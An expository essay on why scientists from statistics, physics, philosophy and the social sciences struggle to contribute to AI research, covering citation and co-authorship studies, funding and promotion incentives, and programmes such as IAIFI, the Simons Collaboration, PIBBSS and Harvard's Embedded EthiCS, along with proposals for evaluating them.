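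Both studies could be right, because entropy doesn't depend on which disciplines a paper cites. If researchers stop citing psychologists and cite the same number of signal-processing engineers instead, the score stays the same.

Li and colleagues also report that about 30% of machine learning's citations come from statistical subjects, including statistical physics. This is only weak encouragement for statisticians and physicists, because the database's categories look unreliable. For research on web search, the paper reports that over 80% of citations come from computational mechanics, which is normally the study of forces and flows by computer. The database probably lists a lot of ordinary machine learning under that heading, and it may also list some under statistics.

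The boundaries inside AI are clearer. Li and colleagues compared the citations between subfields with the number expected if authors ignored subject boundaries. If subfield A publishes 60% of the papers and subfield B publishes 40%, the expected number of citations from A to B, out of 10,000 in total, is 0.6 × 0.4 × 10,000, or 2,400. If the actual number is 600, the ratio is 0.25. Papers in computer vision, language processing and web search cited work in their own subfield 4.4 to 5.3 times as often as expected. Machine learning papers cited each of the other subfields at no more than 0.3 times the expected rate.

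*How Does Research Evolve?* (2026), which covers vision, language and machine learning from 2015 to 2024, reports that these subfields cite themselves only 2.1 to 2.7 times as often as expected. The lower ratios may mean little, because smaller subfields can reach higher ones. A subfield that publishes a third of the papers and cites as much as the others can't exceed 3, even if it cites only itself, while one that publishes a tenth could reach 10.

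So a physicist who impresses vision researchers may not have reached the people who study language models. But researchers in every field cite their own field a lot. To show that AI is unusually closed, someone would have to compare these ratios with those for the branches of chemistry or psychology.

Citation counts are also a poor measure of other fields' influence. A researcher who applies the Bonferroni correction probably won't cite a statistician for it, and a citation doesn't show that the author understood the cited work. In *The Incomplete Bridge*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,006 papers on language models from leading AI venues and the 2,544 psychology publications they cite. AI researchers evidently still read psychology, but the subtitle, "How AI Research (Mis)Engages with Psychology", suggests that they don't always use it well.

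### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers, which takes more commitment than citation. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches, which left 6,442 papers. They classified authors as "pure safety" if their papers contained only safety keywords, "pure ethics" if their papers contained only ethics keywords, and "mixed" otherwise.

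Roytburg and Miller's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. This figure appears to leave out mixed authors, who made up 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations stay on their own side. The three percentages are consistent if one counts only collaborations between pure authors. For example, 1,000 collaborations within safety, 773 within ethics and 361 between the two would give all three.

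Authors who work on only one of the two subjects still collaborate within their own group more often than the roughly 50% expected if they chose partners at random. But calling the field split in two is misleading because it ignores the half of its regular authors who work on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller traced the shortest chains of co-authors that connect safety researchers to ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of them. The figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. They present the 58.0% figure as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile, but that interpretation needs caution. They have better evidence that the fields are far apart, because chains of up to five steps connected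 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, against 21.5% with shuffled labels.

The study shows that people with different concerns about AI tend to work apart, which is a different problem from the one a physicist faces when looking for a job. It doesn't measure the distance between outside scientists and machine learning, because it counts a philosopher and a computer scientist who both write about fairness as the same kind of author. The sample also leaves out journals, where many philosophers, psychologists and statisticians publish most of their work.

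### What earns a promotion

Statisticians discussed the obstacles they face at a 2024 meeting, and Donoho and colleagues published the transcript in January 2026. In it, Abel Rodriguez of the University of California, Santa Cruz, says that academic hiring strongly favours people who develop new methods. He says departments sometimes state this preference openly but more often show it by whom they invite to interviews. PhD students notice this, he says, and avoid collecting, cleaning and labelling data.

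Lin's team spent five years annotating about 9 billion possible variants in the human genome so that other researchers could look up what each one might do. An American assistant professor typically has about six years to earn a permanent post. Someone who spent five of them on a database would have little time left to publish the new methods that hiring and promotion committees want to see.

Lin also told the meeting about ImageNet, the collection of more than 10 million labelled pictures that helped start the deep learning boom. Fei-Fei Li began it in 2006 as an assistant professor, when most of her colleagues were working on methods. The project was very successful, but people rarely hear about assistant professors whose datasets went unused, so this example doesn't show how risky such work usually is.

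Interpretability researchers also need many networks whose internal workings are already known, so that they can test tools that translate activations into text. Building and documenting such a collection would be slow and would involve few new theorems. A statistician who did it well could still have trouble convincing a promotion committee that the work counted as statistics.

The committee in this example belongs to the statistician's own department, and machine learning researchers might value the collection more than the statistician's colleagues would. Lin described the computer science and machine learning communities as "very open", because their members find statistics useful and take the time to learn it. She wondered whether statisticians should make a similar effort to learn engineering.

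Rodriguez named some of the skills statisticians lack. Statistics departments don't regularly teach basic software engineering or version control, which tracks changes to a program. A statistician who invents a better test for circuits may publish it as a formula with a short script. An interpretability researcher needs code that runs on a transformer and still works after the next update, so they may use a worse test that comes with such code. This obstacle should be one of the easiest to remove, especially now that AI systems can write much of the code.

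Training time is limited. Dan Nettleton, a statistician at Iowa State University, doubted that PhD students would get longer to finish, and suggested reducing what every statistician must know so that individuals could specialise in different things. Bhramar Mukherjee of Yale wanted universities to employ teams of permanent staff scientists, with proper careers, to do the large-scale data analysis that professors and students seldom have time for.

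Lin's remark about openness is one statistician's impression, and it concerns a method that machine learning researchers already want. They may be less welcoming to a sociologist who thinks they should not build a product at all.

### Research that belongs to nobody's budget

Rodriguez also said that statisticians who do applied work often "fall through the cracks" between funders. Reviewers for each funding programme judge whether a proposal advances that programme's discipline. A proposal to measure the error rate of an interpretability tool may contain too little new mathematics for a statistics programme and too little new machine learning for a computer science programme. Reviewers for both programmes could reject it even if they agree that someone should do the work.

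Physicists describe the same problem. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) argues that scientists in these fields are well placed to explain how AI works, but that there is little money for such research because funders don't treat it as a core part of the physical sciences. The white paper came out of a March 2025 workshop in Cambridge, Massachusetts, supported by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The workshop was for mathematicians, physicists, astronomers, chemists and materials scientists, along with some AI experts.

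The participants were asking for money for their own fields, and most of their proposals are about using AI to do science. Their complaint about funding is still plausible because it matches what Rodriguez said about statistics and follows from how funders divide their budgets.

Social scientists have a simpler problem, a lack of money, which better coordination between funders won't solve. In *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans argue that the Trump administration has slashed federal funding for the social and behavioural sciences, leaving those disciplines poorly placed to give guidance on AI.

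### Nine pages by May

Researchers usually submit papers to NeurIPS in May and hear the result in September. In recent years the conference has limited the main text to nine pages, and reviewers don't have to read the appendices. A philosophy or statistics journal may accept a paper several times as long, but can easily take a year or more to publish it. Tim Miller's review of how people explain things to each other appeared online in 2017 and in a journal in 2019.

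Li and colleagues measured how long AI conference papers with at least 25 citations took to collect their first 25. The average fell from about 1,150 days at the start of the period they studied to about 700 at the end. A paper that waits two years for journal publication could therefore appear after many competing papers have already had their main influence.

Outsiders can avoid some of the delay by posting a paper online before review, as physicists did long before deep learning, but this doesn't solve the problem of credit. A NeurIPS paper can establish a career in machine learning, but a philosophy department may value it much less than a journal article. A philosopher who wants to reach both audiences may have to write a nine-page conference paper and then a separate article that answers the objections philosophers might raise.

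Work that spans two fields is also hard to review. Suppose a psychologist and a machine learning researcher propose to test whether people can pick the true description of a small network from two candidates. A reviewer from psychology might object that the experimental design is standard, and one from machine learning that the network is too small. Neither is in a good position to judge the combination, which is the new part of the proposal.

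The white paper recommends that funders assemble special panels for such proposals and judge how well a team can work together as well as its members' expertise in their own fields. It also argues that a project applying AI to a scientific problem shouldn't have to invent new AI, since many important results come from using an existing method in a new area. The same principle should apply when scientists bring methods from their own fields to AI research. An old statistical test can be a real contribution to interpretability if nobody has used it there.

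Roytburg and Miller propose joint conference tracks that have both technical and social scientists as reviewers and require the two groups to write papers together. Mixed reviewing is a good idea, but compulsory co-authorship seems less wise because the easiest way to meet the rule is to add a colleague's name.

### Computers and models

Researchers who rely heavily on AI systems can run up large bills. Suppose someone at an AI company uses $2,000 of AI a day at list prices, or $500,000 over 250 working days. At that rate, one person would use up a professor's $200,000 annual grant in 100 days, leaving nothing for salaries.

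A comparison like this exaggerates the difference, because a company doesn't pay list prices for its own models and much of its research requires more computing than a typical academic project. But an academic who can afford only a tenth as much AI assistance will probably try fewer ideas. University rules can make this worse. According to the white paper, grants seldom provide for payments to AI services, even though these services now do much the same job as the computers that grants have long covered.

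Public cloud computing is an expensive alternative because, according to the white paper, cloud companies build their systems to the security and reliability standards that online shops and other businesses need, and scientists have to pay for this whether they need it or not. Some universities and large laboratories have built cheaper systems for research. According to the white paper's forecast, researchers elsewhere will find it increasingly hard to do leading AI research.

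Even outsiders with funding usually can't study the internals of the strongest models, because companies sell access through a service that returns only answers. An outsider can ask such a model thousands of questions, but can't read its activations (its internal signals) or switch off a unit. This rules out mechanistic interpretability, which requires the model's weights. Outputs are enough for some work in AI ethics. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found errors in companies' face-analysis systems using only photographs and the systems' outputs.

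Some companies publish the weights of other models, which solves part of the problem. Gemma-2-9B, the model that Levinson searched for triangles, has about 9 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fit in 18 gigabytes of memory on a single good graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. A model with a trillion weights would need 2,000 gigabytes just to hold its weights, or 25 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Compression can reduce the memory needed, but few philosophy departments have even one such processor.

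An outsider can invent and test a method on a small scale, but finding out whether it works on the strongest models usually requires help from the company that owns them. The physicists who predicted a fractal inside a transformer used a network small enough for almost any university, and the comparison of BERT with 100 random networks involved no expensive training.

### Taking the company's job

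The quickest way for a physicist or statistician to get access is to join an AI company, where the pay is usually much better too. The machine learning community does not exclude all outsiders, and companies want to hire them. Savannah Thais began her argument for teaching ethics to physics students with the number of companies that hire them, and OpenAI was advertising for social scientists in 2019. Rodriguez says that a large share of new statistics PhDs now go into industry and only a minority into universities.

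A scientist who joins a company may give up some independence. The employer can decide which questions to study and which results to publish, and the scientist may hesitate to criticise it. This matters more when outsiders can't check the work. If a company physicist reports that a network adds numbers by rotating angles, anyone can check the claim once the company releases the network, but outsiders have to rely much more on trust when the physicist reports that an unreleased model is safe to sell.

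Research done inside companies may also reach fewer people in other disciplines. In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank reports that companies were overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research, and that social scientists were less likely to cite AI papers written in industry. He worries that the social effects of a system might then go unnoticed until people are already using it.

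Staying at a university does not guarantee independence, since academics can also take money from companies. The white paper proposes more such funding, including joint grants for academic and industrial researchers and postdoctoral posts partly funded by companies. These arrangements would give outsiders access without requiring them to leave their universities. They would also make some of the people best able to criticise a company partly dependent on it, so the contracts should protect the right to publish unwelcome results.

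### Which remedies exist already

Many of the white paper's proposals already had a working example in 2025, though sometimes a small one or one designed for another purpose.

| Proposal | What already existed |
|---|---|
| Shared computing for researchers | NSF's ACCESS programme and the pilot of the National AI Research Resource |
| Grants that cover AI services | Early partnerships between US funding agencies and companies that provide models |
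| Support for people who work in two fields | Fellowships for young researchers and a programme for recently tenured professors |
| Two funders sharing the cost of a project | An NSF programme for scientific software, which could serve as a model for AI |
| Professional programmers to maintain research code | Such posts at some laboratories, but no national service |
| Scientific workshops at AI conferences | A regular workshop on the physical sciences at NeurIPS |
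| Promotion rules that reward work across fields | No example given |
| Periods at universities for industry researchers | No example given |

ACCESS can approve small requests for computing time quickly, which suits a statistician who wants to run a few hundred random networks. The white paper says that ACCESS can't meet the growing demand for graphics processors, and recommends separate government funding to expand academic computing.

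The software programme is a sensible model for funding interpretability research. Technical reviewers judge whether a team can build what it promises, and the scientific division must contribute some of the money, which shows that it wants the result. Under a similar scheme, a statistics programme and a computer science programme could share the cost of testing interpretability tools, so neither would have to regard the whole project as its own.

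Promotion rules will be harder to change because no single funder controls them. Thousands of departments make their own promotion decisions, and most of the professors involved earned their posts under the old rules. A fellowship can pay a young physicist to study neural networks for three years, but when it ends, a physics department still has to decide whether that work counts as physics research.

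## What forms has collaboration taken, and what has come of it?

Anna Golubeva, the physicist who argued with Matthew Schwartz about whether AI needs to be interpretable, began a fellowship of this kind in 2021. She joined Anthropic in 2023, a year before her group of fellows was due to finish, so no physics department had to decide whether her research counted as physics.

Her fellowship came from a research institute. Other outsiders have entered the field through a large grant shared by professors, a three-month fellowship, a weekend competition, or a job teaching philosophy to computer science students. The people who run these programmes have published a fair amount about them, including some frank accounts of what went wrong.

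### An institute for physics and AI

Golubeva was at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which opened in 2020 with money from the NSF. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) leads it, and Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts take part. Jesse Thaler, an MIT physicist, directs the institute. According to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*, the NSF has renewed the grant for five years and raised it from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, or almost $25 million in all.

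Each postdoctoral fellow has mentors in both physics and AI, and usually stays for about three years. The institute also helped create a joint PhD at MIT in physics, statistics and data science, which has produced 20 graduates since 2021. Its 2026 summer school attracted nearly 600 applications for about 100 places, and the organisers expected another 300 people to follow it online.

Eight IAIFI fellows had finished by the time the grant was renewed, and three of them had won faculty posts. IAIFI lists Carolina Cuesta, a cosmologist, in physics at New York University and Di Luo in electrical and computer engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma worked at Anthropic and then joined Boston University as a professor of computer and data science. He now leads that university's part in the institute, according to IAIFI's renewal announcement. Only one of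 the three is in a physics department, which fits the complaint that departments are slow to count such work as their own.

Most fellows use AI to do physics, such as work on images of black holes, signs of dark matter, neutrino detectors and string theory. Of the 15 past and present fellows, Golubeva had the clearest interest in explaining neural networks. Akshunna Dogra has studied how training converges, but hopes to apply the results to quantum field theory. The NSF award abstract includes using physics "to better understand AI itself", but gives far more space to particle colliders, gravitational waves and astronomy. The institute's total of more than 300 peer-reviewed papers is therefore a poor measure of its contribution to interpretability.

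MIT News also reports that building symmetries and other physical principles into networks makes them more interpretable. That is true in a limited sense. An equivariant network responds predictably to a rotated input, but that doesn't show how it distinguishes kinds of particles.

Nobody has measured how much of this research would have happened without the institute. The NSF is funding a study of how university research centres affect collaboration, and the abstract of NSF's *Collaborative Research* describes their long-term impact as a gap in knowledge. *Project Managers Facilitate Interdisciplinary Collaboration in AI Research* (Dalmeijer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of project managers at 25 American AI institutes, who reported communication barriers and inefficient operations. The title credits project managers with helping, but one co-author is IAIFI's managing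 director, so the paper partly reflects managers' views of their own usefulness.

### Seventeen professors and a shared grant

Researchers can join the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, announced in August 2025, without changing jobs. Surya Ganguli of Stanford directs the collaboration, which has 17 principal investigators. Most are physicists, though they include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning. The Simons Foundation offers such collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. Split equally, the maximum would give each investigator about $118,000 a year, including overheads, which might pay for one postdoc but would cover little of the cost of training a large model.

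In Stanford HAI's *Three Reasons Why Universities are Crucial for Understanding AI* (2025), Ganguli argues that companies care more about performance than about a complete scientific understanding, and have little reason to share what they learn. He complains that "walls of secrecy are being erected around these frontier AI companies". The collaboration promises to publish everything and run workshops and summer schools. It still has a link to industry, since the programme for its 2026 annual meeting lists one investigator, Yasaman Bahri, under Google.

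That programme, the Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation Annual Meeting*, describes the first results. Several concern scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the size of the model or the amount of training data. A simple version is

L = L₀ + c / D^α

where L is the error, L₀ is the part of it that more data cannot remove, D is the amount of data, and c and α are constants. Suppose α is 0.1. Doubling the data then removes only about 7% of the removable error, and halving that error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as much data. If α is 0.2, halving it takes only 32 times as much. Companies find α by training many models and fitting a curve. Matthieu Wyart's abstract announces the first theory that predicts α for modern language models, in the case where the shortage is of data and not of model size.

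Wyart also studied artificial languages with a hidden hierarchy, like the phrases within phrases of a real sentence. Deep networks learned these languages, but shallow ones did not. Models that predicted an abstract description of the text, the kind of design LeCun has long promoted, needed much less data than models that predicted the next token.

Michael Douglas reported the collaboration's first solvable models of step-by-step reasoning, which identify when longer reasoning helps, makes no further difference, or does harm. Andrew Saxe, a guest speaker, discussed whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, can create new abilities. In his mathematical model, earlier training limits what the system can do, and rewards only change how often it uses strategies it already has. But in his experiments, rewarded transformers solved problems that had been almost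 impossible for them before. They first got better at single steps and then combined several steps into one. These results suggest that the mathematical model leaves out something important.

Bahri's work is the closest to interpretability. She and her colleagues found that simple statistics about pairs of tokens shape the geometry of the representations that models learn, and that this explains some features common to many language models. An interpretability researcher who finds a shape in a model's activations could use this result to check whether these statistics alone would have produced it.

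The speakers wrote these summaries to advertise their talks. Cengiz Pehlevan writes in one that companies have adopted ideas about efficient training, but doesn't name any. Still, a year is a short time, and a theory that predicts α can be publicly shown to be wrong, which makes it easier to judge than a count of papers. None of the eight talks was about ethics.

### A summer with a mentor

Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), formerly PIBBSS, tries to bring people into AI safety. The neuroscientist Adam Shai was affiliated with it when he helped to find belief states arranged in a triangle inside a transformer. Its fellowship keeps the old name, which stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems. Each fellow normally works with a mentor who already does AI safety research. Applicants do not need to have a project already, because they develop one and find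 a mentor during several rounds of interviews.

The summer 2026 fellowship lasted three months in London, and PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and help with housing. Another group of about 20 is in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. Under terms PIBBSS announced in the summer, they receive $3,000 a month, accommodation, weekday meals and a return flight. Philanthropists pay for most of this. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025) records three grants in April 2025 totaling $1,686,290.

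The first fellowship, in 2022, had 20 fellows and 14 mentors. About five fellows came from philosophy, four from physics or complex systems, four from neuroscience or cognitive science, and three from biology. The rest were economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The fellows spent six weeks reading about AI risk before they started, and attended two retreats.

In its retrospective, PIBBSS judged that at least six to ten of its 20 fellows had made interesting progress, and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12, many of whom had known little or nothing about AI risk beforehand. Some fellows had changed their research direction or career. Eight of the ten mentors who answered a survey thought the summer had been at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise.

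The organisers also acknowledged that fellows had produced too little that other people could read. They partly blamed academic careers, which reward a finished paper over a quick post. When a reader asked why the retrospective did not link to the research, the organisers replied that much of it was still unpublished. They also said they had failed to attract many legal and political theorists or institutional economists.

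The organisers found that about half of the projects on general theories of agency, complex systems and minds gathered momentum, perhaps because philosophers and physicists already ask similar questions. Projects on the safety of present-day machine learning had more difficulty, and those that did well mostly belonged to fellows who already knew some machine learning. A biologist who wants to compare training with natural selection, for instance, has to say what in a network corresponds to an organism or a gene, which is hard without knowing how training works. The organisers admitted that they had not taught enough of this.

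The second fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. According to *Retrospective*, the organisers, Nora and Dusan, required three written reports from each fellow, brought everyone to Prague for six weeks, and ended with public talks that drew about 170 people. They were much happier with the research than in the first fellowship. But the new fellows averaged about three more years of research experience, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from the reports.

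One fellow, the law professor Gabriel Weil, wrote a paper on using liability law to make AI companies pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Another said in the final survey that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might be of no use in interpretability, as Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor would suggest. Learning this in three months is a useful result. Other evidence is weaker, such as a mentor's estimate, included in the organisers' highlights, of a 20% chance that one fellow would "clearly surpass everyone else in AI alignment" (the effort to give AI systems the aims their makers intend).

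In 2024 the fellowship moved to London and shrank to 12 fellows. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that sparse autoencoders find in a model's activations. He found that these features do not activate independently, and that some pairs occur together far more often than others. A researcher who interprets each feature separately could therefore miss what a group of them does together. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on the mathematics of statistical models in which different parameter values give the same predictions.

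PIBBSS reported that six of eight mentors rated the results at 7 out of 10 or higher. One described a fellow's work as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp". The organisers admitted that the group had not been close enough, and that fellows needed more help after they left and more technical support for experiments. They had also cancelled the closing retreat to save money. They share the full report only with funders.

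By the summer of 2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni. The advertisement for the Cape Town group mentions former fellows' posts at Anthropic, Google, Oxford, Harvard and the UK's AI Security Institute. This shows that some fellows do very well afterwards, but the advertisement doesn't give the number who got such jobs.

### Three days in July

Physicists who can't commit to a whole summer may be able to join a weekend event. From 25 to 27 July 2025, Apart Research ran the AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge with PIBBSS and Timaeus, another AI safety organisation. Participants joined online or at local meeting places, and the event offered $2,000 in prizes. The mentors included Paul Riechers, who worked on the belief-state research, and Daniel Kunin, one of the proponents of learning mechanics.

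Participants could submit an experiment or, if they were new to the subject, a written proposal or a review that connected an idea in physics with one in AI. The organisers started from problems, such as how to tell real structure in a network from an artefact of the method, so as not to favour any one branch of physics. They also warned against trusting physical analogies too far, because concepts such as "universality" and "locality" may not carry over to AI, and said physicists should ask when their simplifying assumptions really hold.

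The organisers expected most experiments to give modest evidence for or against an existing idea, which is realistic for three days. They also expected people who already knew both physics and AI safety to benefit most. A short event like this lets physicists find out whether the problems interest them and helps organisers find people worth inviting for longer, so it would be unfair to judge it by the papers that follow.

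### Philosophers in the computer science classroom

None of these programmes does much for AI ethics. The best-documented scheme that does is Harvard's Embedded EthiCS, which places philosophers in computer science courses. The computer scientist Barbara Grosz and the philosopher Alison Simmons founded it in 2017. They had noticed that even students who cared about ethics forgot about it when solving a technical problem. They hoped short, repeated lessons would build a habit that a single separate course could not.

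*Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) describes how a philosopher, usually an advanced PhD student or a postdoc, works with a computer science professor to find an ethical problem in the professor's course material. The philosopher then teaches one or two classes on it and sets an assignment. In three semesters, at most three philosophy PhD students covered 14 courses, from an introduction to computing to graduate classes on data systems.

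In the machine learning course's lesson on discrimination, the philosopher explained different theories of what makes discrimination wrong and introduced a 2016 mathematical result by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues. The result shows that, except in special cases, a risk score can't meet several reasonable standards of fairness at once.

Simple arithmetic can show the conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 50 in the first group and 20 in the second would do it well. A program recommends 80% of the good applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it recommends in each group are good. It therefore recommends 50 people from the first group, ten of them unsuitable, and 20 from the second, four of them unsuitable. Both rates are the same for the two groups, but the program has recommended ten of the 50 unsuitable people in the first group, or 20%, and only four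 of the 80 in the second, or 5%, so an unsuitable applicant is four times as likely to be recommended in the first group.

An imperfect program can't make all three percentages equal when the groups differ in this way. The conflict can be proved mathematically, but the proof doesn't determine which standard should give way, and a philosopher has something to teach about that choice. The students had to design a fair hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

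In each course, more than 80% of the students who answered surveys found the sessions interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. Professors said the burden was modest. Grosz and colleagues found that the lessons worked best when the professor came to the class and the assignment counted towards the grade.

Interest is easy to measure, but a survey may miss the students who had none. In 2023 Sage Lattman, a student journalist, attended a session in a programming course with nearly 200 students and reported in *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* that about 50 came. If 45 of them had called the session interesting, a survey of the room would have shown 90% approval, even though those 45 were less than a quarter of the class.

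Lattman learned to distinguish kinds of responsibility, but not how to foresee harm or what to do if a manager asked for a harmful program. In the assignment she wrote that she would not make a design choice she knew to be harmful, and wondered who would answer differently. Another student called most of the sessions "funny-bad" and thought many of the philosophers did not understand the technical material. Others enjoyed the sessions. A professor of algorithms said his students welcomed the change, and that his course included homework on the mathematics of fairness. The unhappy students' complaint resembles the PIBBSS finding that outsiders who don't know machine learning have trouble saying anything useful about it.

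Demand has still grown since ChatGPT appeared, and more professors want a module than the programme can supply, its director, Matthew Kopec, told the Harvard Gazette in *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025). Harvard has helped Stanford, Toronto and other universities to start similar programmes. Kopec says the philosophers' research has improved too. One of them, Huzeyfe Demirtas, was about to publish a paper on the ethics of using unexplainable systems in policing and health care.

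Other universities have studied whether such lessons work. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) acknowledges that the popularity of embedded ethics has grown faster than the evidence for it, and reports positive results from Northeastern University's own programme.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* describes a study at Toronto, run over several years, that compares students who took the modules with others who did not, and follows them into internships and work placements. It measures awareness of ethical problems and confidence in dealing with them. Horton, Liu and colleagues, who run the Toronto research, concluded in *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?* (2023) that the effectiveness of whole programmes still needed more study. Confidence is an awkward measure of success, because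 a student who had learned how hard these problems are might well feel less of it.

### Who moves, and who stays

| Programme | Money | Who joins | For how long | Who directs the work | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIFI | $4.98 million a year from the NSF | Postdocs and PhD students, mostly in physics | About three years for a fellow | Fellows, with mentors in physics and AI | Papers and software, mostly for physics |
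| Simons Collaboration | Up to $2 million a year from a private charity | 17 established researchers and their groups | Four years, perhaps seven | The researchers | Theories of how networks learn |
| PIBBSS fellowship | Philanthropic grants, including $1.69 million in April 2025 | PhD students and postdocs from many fields | Three months | Fellow and AI safety mentor | Early research and changes of career |
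| Physics challenge | $2,000 in prizes | Physicists and AI safety researchers | Three days | Participants, on suggested problems | Small experiments and proposals |
| Embedded EthiCS | University posts, with NSF help for pilots elsewhere | Philosophy PhD students and postdocs | One or two classes in each course | Philosopher and computer science professor | Teaching |

PIBBSS does the most to bring outsiders into AI research. It chooses mentors from AI safety and counts a change of career as a success. This gives fellows quick access to people who know the open problems, but it may also teach them to see those problems as their mentors do. The Simons researchers keep their own posts and standards, and can spend years on a question that no company needs answered. IAIFI was set up to keep people working across physics and AI, yet two of its first four fellows went on to Anthropic. One of them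 returned to a university, which suggests the move need not be permanent.

Embedded EthiCS sends philosophers to teach in another department without asking them to change fields. They have little influence on research there because they leave after a class or two. A philosopher who spent a year in a group building hiring software could affect its design. The students may one day influence such designs themselves, but that would take much longer.

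These programmes have contributed far more to interpretability than to ethics. The Simons theorists study learning in general, and PIBBSS fellows have worked directly on the internals of models. PIBBSS is the only one of the five that can reasonably claim to serve both subjects, though its work on ethics is limited. Two of its 20 fellows in 2022 worked on the ethics of machine learning, and Weil's paper was about law. Looking back on the 2023 fellowship, the organisers wrote that they had made more progress with people who study brains, evolution and dynamical systems than with people who study societies. Demirtas's paper on unexplained decisions shows that one person can work on both subjects, but it was a by-product of a teaching job.

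### A fairer test

Nearly all the figures come from people who run the programmes and need to persuade funders to keep paying for them. The PIBBSS retrospectives are more candid than most documents of this kind, but the organisers still decided what counted as interesting progress. Selection is a bigger problem, because a programme that picks the best of several hundred applicants will have successful alumni even if it teaches them nothing.

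The IAIFI summer school, which has six applicants for every place, and PIBBSS could both measure their effect on careers by choosing at random among qualified applicants. Suppose PIBBSS finds 40 suitable people for 20 places and draws lots. Suppose also that five years later, 12 of the 20 fellows work on AI safety, as do eight of the 20 who lost the draw. PIBBSS would probably list all 12 fellows on its website, but it could take credit for about four of those careers.

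Even that result would be uncertain. The shares are 60% and 40%, and the standard error of the difference is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 20) ≈ 0.15

or 15 percentage points, so a gap of 20 points could easily be luck. With five such years combined, there would be 100 people on each side and the standard error would fall to about 7 points, which is small enough to be convincing. Organisers who dislike lotteries could at least follow the applicants they only just rejected, which costs little more than an annual email.

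Careers are also only part of what matters. For interpretability, an evaluator could ask experts to grade research without knowing who had been a fellow, and check after a few years whether anyone outside the programme had used it. A new method would get credit for finding model faults that existing methods had missed. The Simons Collaboration is harder to test, because an evaluator can't select a team of 17 professors by lottery. But its members could publish their predictions of α before anyone trains the models, and count how many were right.

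For embedded ethics, the evaluator could give students an ordinary design task a year after the course, with a serious problem hidden in it and no mention of ethics. For example, the task might be to write a program that ranks job applicants using past hiring records that favour one group. Graders who did not know which students had taken the modules would count how many noticed the problem and record what they proposed to do. Half the courses could get their module a year late, for comparison. Harvard already has more requests for modules than it can meet, so some professors will have to wait anyway.
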